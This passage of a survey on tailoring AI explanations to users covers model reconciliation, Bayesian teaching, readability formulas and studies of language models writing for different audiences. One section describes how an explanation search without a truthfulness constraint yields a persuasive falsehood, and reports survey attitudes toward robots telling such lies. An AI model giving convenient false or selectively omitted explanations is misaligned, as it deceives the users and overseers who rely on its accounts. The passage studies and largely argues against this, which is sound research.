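Knowing what users care about doesn't reveal what they have misunderstood. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for selecting facts that would lead the user to the same conclusion as the system. This calculation replaces the hand-written scores in Wallis and Shortliffe's causal chains.

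Chakraborti and colleagues designed *model reconciliation* for planning programs, which look for the series of actions that reaches a goal at the lowest total cost. A planning model lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's cost, requirements and effects. The user's model may differ from the system's, so a plan that is optimal in the system's model may look wasteful or impossible to the user. The explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan optimal there too. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation that ignores the user's model a "soliloquy", a term that also fits MYCIN's printed rules.

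### Finding the shortest set of corrections

Let $M_S$ be the system's model, $M_U$ the user's model, and $C(\pi,M)$ the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$. The system's plan, $\pi^*$, is the cheapest in $M_S$. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections $E$ that also makes it the cheapest in the user's corrected model:

$$E_{\min}=\arg\min_{E}|E|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,M_U+E)=\min_{\pi}C(\pi,M_U+E)$$

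Every correction must also agree with $M_S$.

Suppose a delivery robot takes a route of cost 9. The user expects it to take a corridor route of cost 5 or, failing that, a lift route of cost 7, because they don't know that both are closed. The robot's model and the user's also differ on three facts that don't affect the route, such as which meeting rooms are free.

The search starts from the user's model and tries each correction alone, then each pair, and so on, until the robot's route is optimal in the corrected model.

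| Corrections | Cheapest route in the user's model | Is the robot's route explained? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 5 | No |
| The lift is closed | Corridor, 5 | No |
| The corridor is closed | Lift, 7 | No |
| Both are closed | The robot's route, 9 | Yes |

The robot needs to give only two of the five facts. A user who already knows about the corridor needs only the fact about the lift.

The search can be slow, because checking each combination means solving a planning problem. On one test problem, it took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and almost two hours when they had ten. The explanations were often short. In two of the three kinds of problem that Chakraborti and colleagues tested, one to three corrections out of ten were enough.

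A short explanation can stop working when the user learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of the Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm, and telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to be missing a step. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that stays valid whichever of the remaining differences the user discovers. In this example, it consists of two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

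The idea can also apply to a single decision, if the goal is to correct the user's model so that it produces that decision. The refused loan applicant has a score of 74 and 14 accounts paid on time. Suppose she thinks the bank refuses people with 17 or fewer such accounts only if their score is 70 or lower. She would expect approval, and correcting the score limit to 75 would be enough to explain the refusal. The bank can make that correction only if it knows what she believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook, treats LIME as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. LIME therefore can't take account of what she already knows.

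### How people respond to the corrections

A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, tested the method on people. The researchers first asked 22 participants to play a robot in a damaged building and explain its routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 who had no limit mostly marked every difference, while the 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently produce such explanations, but the researchers had expected them to leave out irrelevant details without being told to.

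Another 27 participants played the robot's commander in a game. They saw a route on their own map, could give up a few points for an explanation, and judged whether the route was the best one or merely possible. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. But nobody judged the same routes without access to an explanation, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped.

The game also exposed a weakness in the theory, which assumes that users can find the best plan as reliably as the system can. When the route was already the best on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. When their map showed a better route, they asked only about 60% of the time. Some users may therefore hear that the corridor and lift are closed and still not realise that the robot's route is the best one left. The robot would need to tell them that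 too.

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. In the study's 2018 preprint, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that matched the user's expectations needed none but had an average cost of 16. A compromise had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The averages cover different mixes of maps, so the real differences may be larger or smaller. In the delivery example, the robot can't do what the user expects because both routes the user expects are closed.

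### When the system doesn't know what the user believes

Overestimating what the user knows is worse than underestimating it. If the system wrongly assumes that the user knows about the corridor, the robot will mention only the lift, and the user will still wonder why it didn't take the corridor. The opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary sentence to the explanation.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, give each uncertain belief a probability, which could come from a method such as knowledge tracing. They then calculate an explanation's *robustness*, the total probability of the user models in which it works:

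$$R(E)=\sum_{i\,:\,\pi^*\text{ is cheapest in }M_i+E}P(M_i)$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user knows about the corridor and, independently, a 20% chance that the user knows about the lift.

| Explanation | Works for users who already know about | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both closures | 0.14 |
| "The corridor is closed" | The lift | 0.20 |
| "The lift is closed" | The corridor | 0.70 |
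| "Both are closed" | Either, both or neither | 1.00 |

Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation with a robustness of 1 *conformant*. To find one, they only need to check that the plan is optimal in the most permissive user model, where every uncertain obstacle is absent, and still possible in the most restrictive one, where every uncertain obstacle is present. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for checking each model separately.

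Conformant explanations can be redundant. In 15 test problems, 25 of the 56 corrections concerned things the simulated user might already have known. The system can shorten an explanation by first asking what the user knows. If the user says yes to "Do you know that the corridor is closed?", the robot only has to mention the lift.

The same calculation works for a group by treating its members as possible versions of one user. If a bank sends every customer the same letter, a conformant letter would have to include every fact that any customer needed, and most customers would have to read facts meant for someone else.

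Another option is to let users say what they expected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), users ask why the system didn't do something else, and the system adds their alternative to the problem as a constraint. If a user asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, the system can try to plan a route through it and report if none exists. This method doesn't need a model of the user's beliefs, but the user has to know what to ask.

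### Using language models to estimate the user's model

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model uses the user's question to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, so nobody has to write out the user's model in full. For example, someone who asks why the robot avoided a corridor probably thinks the corridor is open.

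The robot, rather than the user, may be wrong if the corridor has just reopened. To allow for this, *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which either side can correct the other. The conversation begins when the user interrupts or does something that conflicts with the robot's expectations, and a language model processes what the user says.

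Other researchers use language models to draw inferences from people's actions. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), the model proposes hypotheses about a person's preferences and updates the probability of each hypothesis after every action. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies a similar method to a partner's goal in a construction task. For each possible goal, the model generates the actions a person would plausibly take and compares them with what the partner has done. These methods estimate what people want, but a robot would still need to know whether the user has heard about the corridor.

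Such estimates may be unreliable, as Watanabe and Ishimaru found with workplace messages. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a model can pass a common test of reasoning about beliefs with a rule of thumb, such as "people look for things where they last saw them." Choosing an explanation is harder because it requires predicting how a statement will change someone's beliefs.

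### The same search can find a convincing lie

The rule that every correction must agree with the system's own model is easy to remove. Suppose the corridor and lift routes both start in the lobby. Without the rule, the search would return the false statement "the lobby is closed" instead of the two true corrections, because it rules out both routes with a single correction. The user would have no reason to doubt it, since it makes the robot's route look sensible.

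Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine a similar case, a search after an earthquake in which someone asks a teammate to explain a roundabout route. The real reason was several piles of rubble, but the teammate could give a quicker explanation by falsely saying that one door was blocked. About 60% of participants approved when they imagined telling this lie to a robot. They were less positive about telling it to a human, especially one who would find out. Across the survey's scenarios, participants tended to be either clearly for or clearly against deception.

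More people accepted an explanation that was true of the building but had played no part in planning the route. Only 15% objected when one human gave such an explanation to another. The explanation is unfaithful to how the route was planned, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the building.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these lies with those of doctors, who have sometimes withheld bad news because they thought it would harm a patient's recovery. They give reasons not to rely on the comparison: doctors and patients increasingly reject the practice, users may not understand their relationship with a machine the way patients understand theirs with a doctor, and deception erodes the trust it depends on. They also cite *Chester v Afshar*, a 2004 case in which a surgeon was held liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis.

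People's approval of a white lie in an imagined rescue doesn't show that customers would accept one from a bank, which benefits if they stop complaining. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* considers lying in negotiation, and makes its permissibility depend on whether one side has invited the other's trust. A bank surely invites its customers' trust when it explains its own decision to them.

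Keeping the original rule prevents deliberate falsehoods, but the system can still mislead by leaving things out. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that asking what users know in order to tell them less could count as "lying by omission", although people select reasons in much the same way. Formal corrections have an advantage over free text here because a regulator could automatically compare each one with the bank's model and see which differences the bank had left uncorrected.

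### Choosing examples that change the user's mind

Model reconciliation tells users what they have wrong. *Bayesian teaching* instead shows them examples and lets them work it out. The system needs an estimate of how likely the user considers each hypothesis $h$ before seeing any examples. It then chooses the examples $D$ that make the user's belief in the right hypothesis, $h^*$, as strong as possible:

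$$P(h^*\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h^*)\,P(h^*)}{\sum_h P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Suppose the refused applicant is 80% sure that the bank refuses everyone with a score of 75 or lower, and gives the real rule a 20% chance. She also allows a 5% chance that any given decision departs from the rule. Telling her about a refused applicant with a score of 73 and 15 accounts does not change her beliefs, because both rules predict that refusal. Telling her about an approved applicant with a score of 74 and 20 accounts raises her belief in the real rule to (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 0.83, because only the real rule predicts that approval.

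Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, tested the method on 631 people. Each participant saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image classifier had given each. The researchers chose 100 photographs the classifier had labelled wrongly and 50 it had labelled correctly.

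For each photograph $d^*$ and the classifier's label $y^*$, they scored sets of four example images:

$$P_T(D\mid y^*,d^*)\propto f_L(y^*\mid d^*,D)$$

Here $f_L$ is the probability that a simulated learner who has seen the examples will choose the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong. The researchers used examples that scored above 0.8 rather than searching for the best possible set. The full explanation also included heatmaps.

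| | No explanation | Examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions correct | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Correct when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. Yang and colleagues call this *belief projection*. It was strongest for familiar categories, which people found easy to label and expected the classifier to label correctly too. The explanations weakened this assumption, so people spotted more errors but also doubted more correct labels.

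The overall gain depends on the classifier's unusually high share of errors. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, the explanations would have lowered their share of correct predictions from about 80% to 75%. The explanations would have raised that share only if the classifier had been right less than about 64% of the time. They might still be worthwhile if missing an error were much worse than doubting a correct label.

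The heatmaps accounted for most of the improvement in spotting errors. Well-chosen examples helped people predict correct labels but made no significant difference when the classifier was wrong. This may be partly because the simulated learner was built from the same network as the classifier and was the same for every participant. The learner's scores predicted how well people would do when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. To tailor the examples to one person, a designer would have to replace the simulated learner with an estimate of what that person believes.

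## How well language models write for a stated audience

Estimating what one person believes takes information that a bank rarely has about its customers. The simplest current method is to skip that estimate, tell a language model who the reader is, and ask it to write for them. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used prompts that named a concept and asked for "a clear explanation suitable for" either the general public or domain experts.

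A bank could give a language model the refused applicant's attribution, "ExternalRiskEstimate −0.5, NumSatisfactoryTrades −0.5", and ask for a version for a customer. The model might return: "Your risk score and your record of paying accounts on time counted against you equally, like two weights on the same side of a scale. Building a longer record of on-time payments could help." This version is longer, uses simpler words, and includes a comparison that helps the customer picture the result. It also changes the content by leaving out the figures and ending with advice that the attribution doesn't contain.

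### What a readability formula measures

Researchers often check such rewrites with a readability formula. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known, Flesch Reading Ease, in 1948:

$$\text{Reading Ease}=206.835-1.015\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. A score of 60 to 70 counts as plain English, and one below 30 as very difficult. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 206.835 − 20.3 − 126.9, or about 59.6. The Flesch-Kincaid formula converts the same two averages into a US school grade, which for this text is 9.9 (about age 15).

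Neither formula accounts for meaning. Suppose a data scientist draws the bank's rule as a decision tree and writes to the applicant, "The first split sent you left. The next one put you in a bad leaf." Every word has one syllable and the sentences average 7.5 words, so the text scores about 115, which is beyond the easy end of the usual scale. To understand it, the applicant would need to know that a split is a question about her file and a leaf is the decision at the end of a branch. By contrast, "Unfortunately, the bank refused your application" scores about 3, although she would understand it at once.

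Such short samples exaggerate the problem, because Flesch designed the formula for passages of about 100 words. But longer samples still have the problem, since reversing the word order of every sentence would leave any text's score unchanged.

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's judgements of readability and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with those judgements. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports slightly higher correlations, from 0.32 to 0.58, for a Flesch formula across five datasets. Both papers found that language models predict people's judgements better than the formulas do. Cachola and colleagues think this is partly because the models take account of the background knowledge a text requires. People's judgements of readability are closer to how well readers think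 they understand a text than to how well they actually do, so even a perfect correlation with those judgements wouldn't show that readers had understood.

### Writing for three levels of education

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognise the audience a model was writing for. The researchers had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and kept 13,392 after removing duplicates and very specialised ones. They then asked models to explain the answers to adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

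For 400 of the questions, participants read GPT-4's explanations without knowing who each was written for, and chose the education level it suited. Three people judged each explanation, and their majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Participants judged most explanations suitable for high school.

For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 of the questions. They took the elementary versions from a forum for simple explanations, the high-school versions from blogs and general-interest pages, and the graduate versions from research papers. Participants matched 79% of these to the right level. The comparison somewhat favours the human-chosen texts, because readers can easily recognise a passage from a research paper even if it explains the topic poorly.

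GPT-4 did change its writing in the right direction, as these averages for the full set of questions show:

| | Elementary school | High school | Graduate school | No level stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

But the changes were too small. A score of 53.8 usually corresponds to the last years of high school, so GPT-4's text for someone who left school at about ten was still far too hard by this measure. Joshi and colleagues use the term *interpretation collapse* for this pattern, in which the scores differ but mostly fall between high-school and college level. One of the smaller models they tested, a version of DeepSeek R1, scored almost the same at all three levels.

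Some questions also seemed to make GPT-4 more likely to write at one level, whatever the audience. When people mistook a high-school or graduate explanation for an elementary one, the question tended to resemble those on the forum for simple explanations. GPT-4 may have learned to answer such questions simply.

In the second experiment, adult learners reported what they got from the explanations. They had an elementary, high-school or graduate education, and the graduates had studied physics or psychology. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept that was new to them and connected it to something they already knew. If nothing in it was new, they then saw a harder version, and if they couldn't connect the new concept to anything they knew, they saw an easier one.

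The researchers used only explanations that people in the first experiment had matched to the right level, which should have helped GPT-4. Even so, physics graduates found the graduate version informative for only 19% of the questions. Across all groups, the texts chosen by people were about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's. These figures are based on learners' own reports, not on tests of what they had learned.

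The GPT-4 version in both experiments dates from June 2023, so the results are a record of what models could do then.

### Tests of newer models

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested models from 2025 to see whether a chatbot could offer a slider that makes an answer simpler or more complex. In a trial with 16 people, most of whom had scientific backgrounds, 13 liked having the slider, but 10 wanted the levels to be more distinct.

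The researchers then gave the models 98 scientific questions with reference answers and asked for five versions of each answer, one each for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. They measured jargon (the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones), information (the number of separate facts) and length. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps from college student to senior researcher.

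| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models nearly always wrote more for more advanced readers, but were much less consistent about using harder words or adding facts. Sometimes the extra length came from explaining a term in simple language, which an expert does not need.

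This test is harder than it looks, because few human writers could reliably distinguish a postdoctoral researcher from a senior one as an audience. Five versions in random order would show jargon rising at every step only one time in 120, so a score of 51% is well above chance, although Panigrahi and August describe it as close to chance. At the first step, from college student to junior PhD student, jargon rose for 88% to 100% of questions. When the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, the best model raised jargon at every step for 80% of questions, though GPT-5.1 did so for only 18%. Models are best at writing for audiences that differ widely, as when a bank wants one letter for customers and another for loan officers.

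These were answers to science questions, however. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had language models turn SHAP values into prose, which is closer to the bank's problem. The values came from models that predict diabetes and stroke, and the readers were patients, clinicians and data scientists. The researchers compared a single prompt naming the reader with XstrAI, a system in which one role plans the explanation, another writes it, and a third checks it and can send it back twice.

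The researchers compared each text's sentences with public health pages written for patients and with research papers written for the other two groups, to see whom the text suited. When the prompt simply named a patient as the reader, the text most resembled writing for patients in only 1% to 4% of stroke cases and 21% to 27% of diabetes cases, depending on the model. With XstrAI, it did so in 79% of stroke cases and 99% of diabetes cases. The models were Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, both recent, so newer models still have this problem.

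Part of the gap may reflect the topic, because a paragraph about a model and its features will resemble a machine-learning paper even in plain language. But the Flesch-Kincaid grades were also odd, because with the single prompt Gemma 4 wrote at a higher grade for patients (10.4) than for data scientists (8.5). XstrAI's patient versions averaged grade 12.1, well above the eighth-grade level in the policy that Abba Omar and colleagues gave their engineers.

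A more technical alternative changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, first extracted typical traits of eleven groups, such as philosophers and game developers, from their posts on question-and-answer forums. For each trait $j$, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) for a statement like "I understand game development" and for its negation. They then added the differences to the activations $a$ while the model wrote:

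$$\hat{a}=a+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,(a_j^{+}-a_j^{-})$$

The weight $w_j$ is larger for traits more typical of the group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. This method tailored explanations significantly better than prompting did, but explanations more specific to the group tended to be less factual. The models were small and from 2024, and a better model might follow a plain prompt more closely. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank using a commercial chatbot wouldn't have.

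### Versions that readers could not tell apart

Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, tried to give models more precise instructions. Their system, COMPASS, explains plans for teams of robots and people, such as who should lay the foundations of an office building and who should install the wiring. It fills in a prompt with the type of reader (AI expert, domain expert such as a finance manager, or non-expert), a level of detail, a tone and a format. It chooses the last three by combining an estimate of the user's attention and understanding with a record of which explanations similar users have accepted.

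In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote explanations for every combination of these settings, 36 for the building site and 36 for a farm. Five academics with computer science backgrounds then judged which reader each was for. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worst on the explanations for non-experts, recognising 36.7% of them for the building site and 23.3% for the farm.

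Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the plans were to blame, since they were full of phrases like "Pareto optimality" (a plan is Pareto-optimal if improving it in one respect, such as cost, would make it worse in another). The study's design probably contributed too. It used every combination of instructions, so half of the explanations for non-experts were also meant to have a technical, formal tone, and a judge who took one of those for an expert's version was arguably reading it correctly.

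Another 32 people rated explanations from the same system. They usually recognised the tone, but 12 of the 19 who saw an explanation of the building plan that was meant to be detailed called it a summary. Participants then chose the detail, tone and format they wanted and rated a new version. Of the 96 ratings for the building plan, 40 rose, 30 fell and 26 stayed the same. People may not know which settings will suit them until they see the result, or the model may not have followed the settings closely enough for their choices to make a difference.

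### A tailored assistant in a timed test

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people use tailored answers to complete tasks. They adapted an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's data-management software so that it gave novices simple, detailed explanations with step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon. The researchers estimated each person's expertise from their job and experience.

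The model always complied when the researchers asked for a particular length, but when they asked for text that was easier or harder to read, it complied only 53% of the time, or 76% after they searched for a better prompt. The newer models in Panigrahi and August's study also followed instructions about length more reliably than instructions about wording.

Sixteen users of the software each took two ten-minute tests of eight questions, one with the tailored assistant and the other with the ordinary assistant. Three experts never asked the assistant anything, which left 13 people.

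| | Ordinary assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| Ease of understanding the answers (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.46 |
| Fit with the user's expertise (1 to 5) | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| Correct answers, where the user consulted the assistant | 58.1% | 62.0% |

People found the tailored assistant more helpful but harder to understand, and thought it fitted their expertise slightly less well. The differences are small and there were few participants, so they could be due to chance. Novices and experts scored higher with tailoring, while those in between scored lower.

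Li and colleagues suspected that the novices' answers were too long to read in the time allowed. They therefore asked four of the novices to revisit some of their own earlier questions and compare the two assistants' answers, with no time limit. This time the novices preferred the tailored answer 86% of the time for ease of understanding and 79% for helpfulness. They liked the examples and the step-by-step directions.

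This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it. The follow-up used only questions on which the assistant had been helpful. It also changed the time available and had people compare answers instead of using them. A direct test would give novices long and short tailored answers under the same time limit. In practice, an assistant could start with a short answer and let the user ask for more.

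The researchers also found that judging expertise from the way people write can mislead a system. In their earlier data, experts had written longer questions with more jargon, but in the test novices did, because they copied the wording of the exam. A system that relied on these signs would have given the novices terse, technical answers, which they were least able to use.

### What a rewrite can lose

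Companies have good reasons to let models do this writing. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which medical writers spent more than 165 minutes on average on a single plain-language summary, and language models cut drafting time by over 40%. The rewrites can also help readers. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original or simplified versions of 31 difficult texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Those who read the simplified versions answered 3.9 percentage points more of the multiple-choice questions correctly and rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The gain in measured comprehension was modest, and it came from a method Google had designed to lose as little information as possible.

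Other methods lose more information. XstrAI's patient versions left out all the patient's measurements, such as their blood sugar level. A language model that read these versions correctly identified which way 70% of the features had pushed the prediction, compared with 99% when a single prompt had named the patient as the reader. The text may have been vague rather than wrong about some of the other features. But an early draft for one stroke patient listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive prediction when it had pushed the prediction the other way, a mistake that the checking step caught.

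XstrAI also moved features that a patient can change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places, and moved features like age down. Musicco and colleagues intended this and consider it legitimate. The new order may well be more useful, but a patient will probably assume that the first feature listed mattered most to the model, so the explanation becomes less faithful unless it mentions the reordering. The five lay readers in their survey rated the texts 4.2 out of 5 for understanding which factors had influenced the prediction, but nobody checked whether they had the factors right.

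Models also easily drop qualifications, sometimes because they are told to. For *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), an entry in a competition to simplify medical evidence, the developers told a model to remove confidence intervals, risk ratios and p-values but keep the numbers of participants and studies. Suppose a review reports that a drug reduced heart attacks, with a risk ratio of 0.80 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.16. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in risk to a 16% increase, so the drug may not work. With those statistics removed, readers would learn only that the drug reduced heart attacks. The developers also told the model to keep the original wording and add no explanations, so it could not express the uncertainty in words instead.

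Single words can carry qualifications too. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers preferred a model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements, but the model had replaced technical terms with less precise general phrases. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that models are less likely to indicate that a word can have several senses when they write definitions in simplified language. Readers would struggle to notice either loss without the original for comparison.

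When Jiang and colleagues asked ten models to explain 2,194 concepts related to well-being, the explanations for experts scored lower for accuracy than those for the public. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.72 out of 5 for the public and 3.41 for experts. Two other language models judged accuracy by comparing each explanation with a definition from Wikipedia or a dictionary, so they may have marked down some expert versions for going beyond that definition. But expert versions also contain more specific claims, so there are more chances for error.

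A rewrite can keep every fact and qualification and still not tell readers what they wanted to know. *What Experts Say vs. What People Hear* (2026), from .txtlab, a research group at McGill University, describes a patient going home after a stroke with accurate, reasonably clear instructions about medication and rehabilitation. The patient may be wondering whether they will be able to work again, or whether their symptoms are normal, and shortening the sentences in the instructions wouldn't answer either question.

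The project draws on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued in the 1970s that audiences interpret a message through their own experience and may take from it a meaning the author didn't intend. For example, a doctor may recommend an exercise programme to help a patient recover, but a patient who is exhausted or has no help at home may hear an unrealistic demand. The researchers plan to map what clinicians mean, what patients hear and where these differ, and to have a language model write alternatives that address the differences. They also want the system to show what it has kept, what it has reframed and why, which would make losses like those in XstrAI's patient versions easier to spot.

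The project has no results yet, but its diagnosis fits much of the evidence. Abba Omar and colleagues thought their engineers had failed to imagine what a patient would want to know, and a model given only the word "patient" has little more information to work from. Naming a demographic group instead would risk the stereotyped guesses about ability that Weissburg and colleagues found. A model could describe the refused applicant's risk score in plain English but leave out whether a second refusal would lower it, which may be what she most wants to know. The model can't infer that from the word "customer" in a prompt, so it would have to ask her.

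## Checking understanding during a conversation

If the model did ask her, the bank would also learn whether she had understood its first explanation. It can't learn this from a letter, because the letter is the same whether or not the customer follows it, and most customers won't write back. Complaints are a poor sign of misunderstanding too, since few of the heart professionals who misread a SHAP diagram complained about it.

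A system can detect that an explanation has failed only if it has a response from the user and a rough estimate of how a user who understood would have responded. Chatbots get responses all the time, but a large Oxford-led medical trial suggests that responses alone aren't enough.

### Medical advice that got lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in one or two of ten scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

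Some participants had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The gap was much wider for naming at least one relevant condition:

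| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than this, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in both directions between users and the model. Users left things out, which explains much of the drop between the first two rows. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

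Users then struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. The users' final lists were shorter, but only 38.7% of the conditions on them were relevant, so users chose little better than at random.

The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

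The first row of the table may slightly overstate the models' performance, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists. The data also date from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But a company can't confirm this by testing its chatbot on another chatbot. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to people's.

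The researchers discovered the lost advice by asking people what they had concluded. A chatbot could ask users the same question before the conversation ends and correct any mistakes.

### Keeping the plan behind the words

Once a user's reply reveals a problem, the system has to work out what to change. Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris, who also designed TAILOR, developed a method for this in the late 1980s. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes how it works:

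1. The system starts with a goal for the user, such as wanting the user to know what a term means.
2. It searches a library of strategies for ones that could achieve the goal. It chooses between them using its user model, the conversation so far, how specific each strategy is, and whether the strategy depends on unproven assumptions about the user.
3. It breaks the strategy into smaller goals until each one corresponds to something it can put into words. If the wording needs a term that the user doesn't seem to know, it adds a goal to define the term.
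4. It saves the whole plan, including the purpose of each part, the strategies it could have used instead, and the assumptions it made.
5. When the user replies, it consults the saved plan to interpret the reply and, if necessary, tries another strategy for the same goal.

Paris demonstrates this with a program that advises people how to improve their Lisp code. The program recommends replacing the command "setq" with "setf", which also stores a value but works in more situations. When the user asks why, the program answers that the change will make the code easier to maintain, and the user asks why again.

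MYCIN would have interpreted the second "why" as a question about its larger aim and explained why maintainable code is desirable. The newer program checks its plan, interprets the question as being about its last statement, and explains that "setf" can assign a value to any "generalized variable". The user asks what a generalized variable is and replies "Huh?" to the definition.

"Huh?" contains almost no information, but the plan shows that the program was explaining a term and had just used a definition, so it gives examples next. A program that fills in fixed templates could only have repeated itself.

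Because the plan records assumptions, a system could in principle also check which of them was wrong. The program doesn't do this in Paris's example. Its definition relies on the term "accessor function", and so do the examples it gives next, so they wouldn't help a user who didn't understand that term. Paris describes several prototypes built this way but no test of whether their users understood more.

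A bank could use the same idea with a language model. Along with each letter, the system would store a list of what the customer must already know to understand it, such as what a risk score measures. If the refused applicant replied that she didn't understand, the system could ask her about those items before trying a new explanation.

### Correcting conclusions that users don't know are wrong

Unlike a user who types "Huh?", people who read more into an explanation than it contains usually haven't noticed a problem. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) presents a chatbot that looks in users' questions for conclusions the explanation doesn't support.

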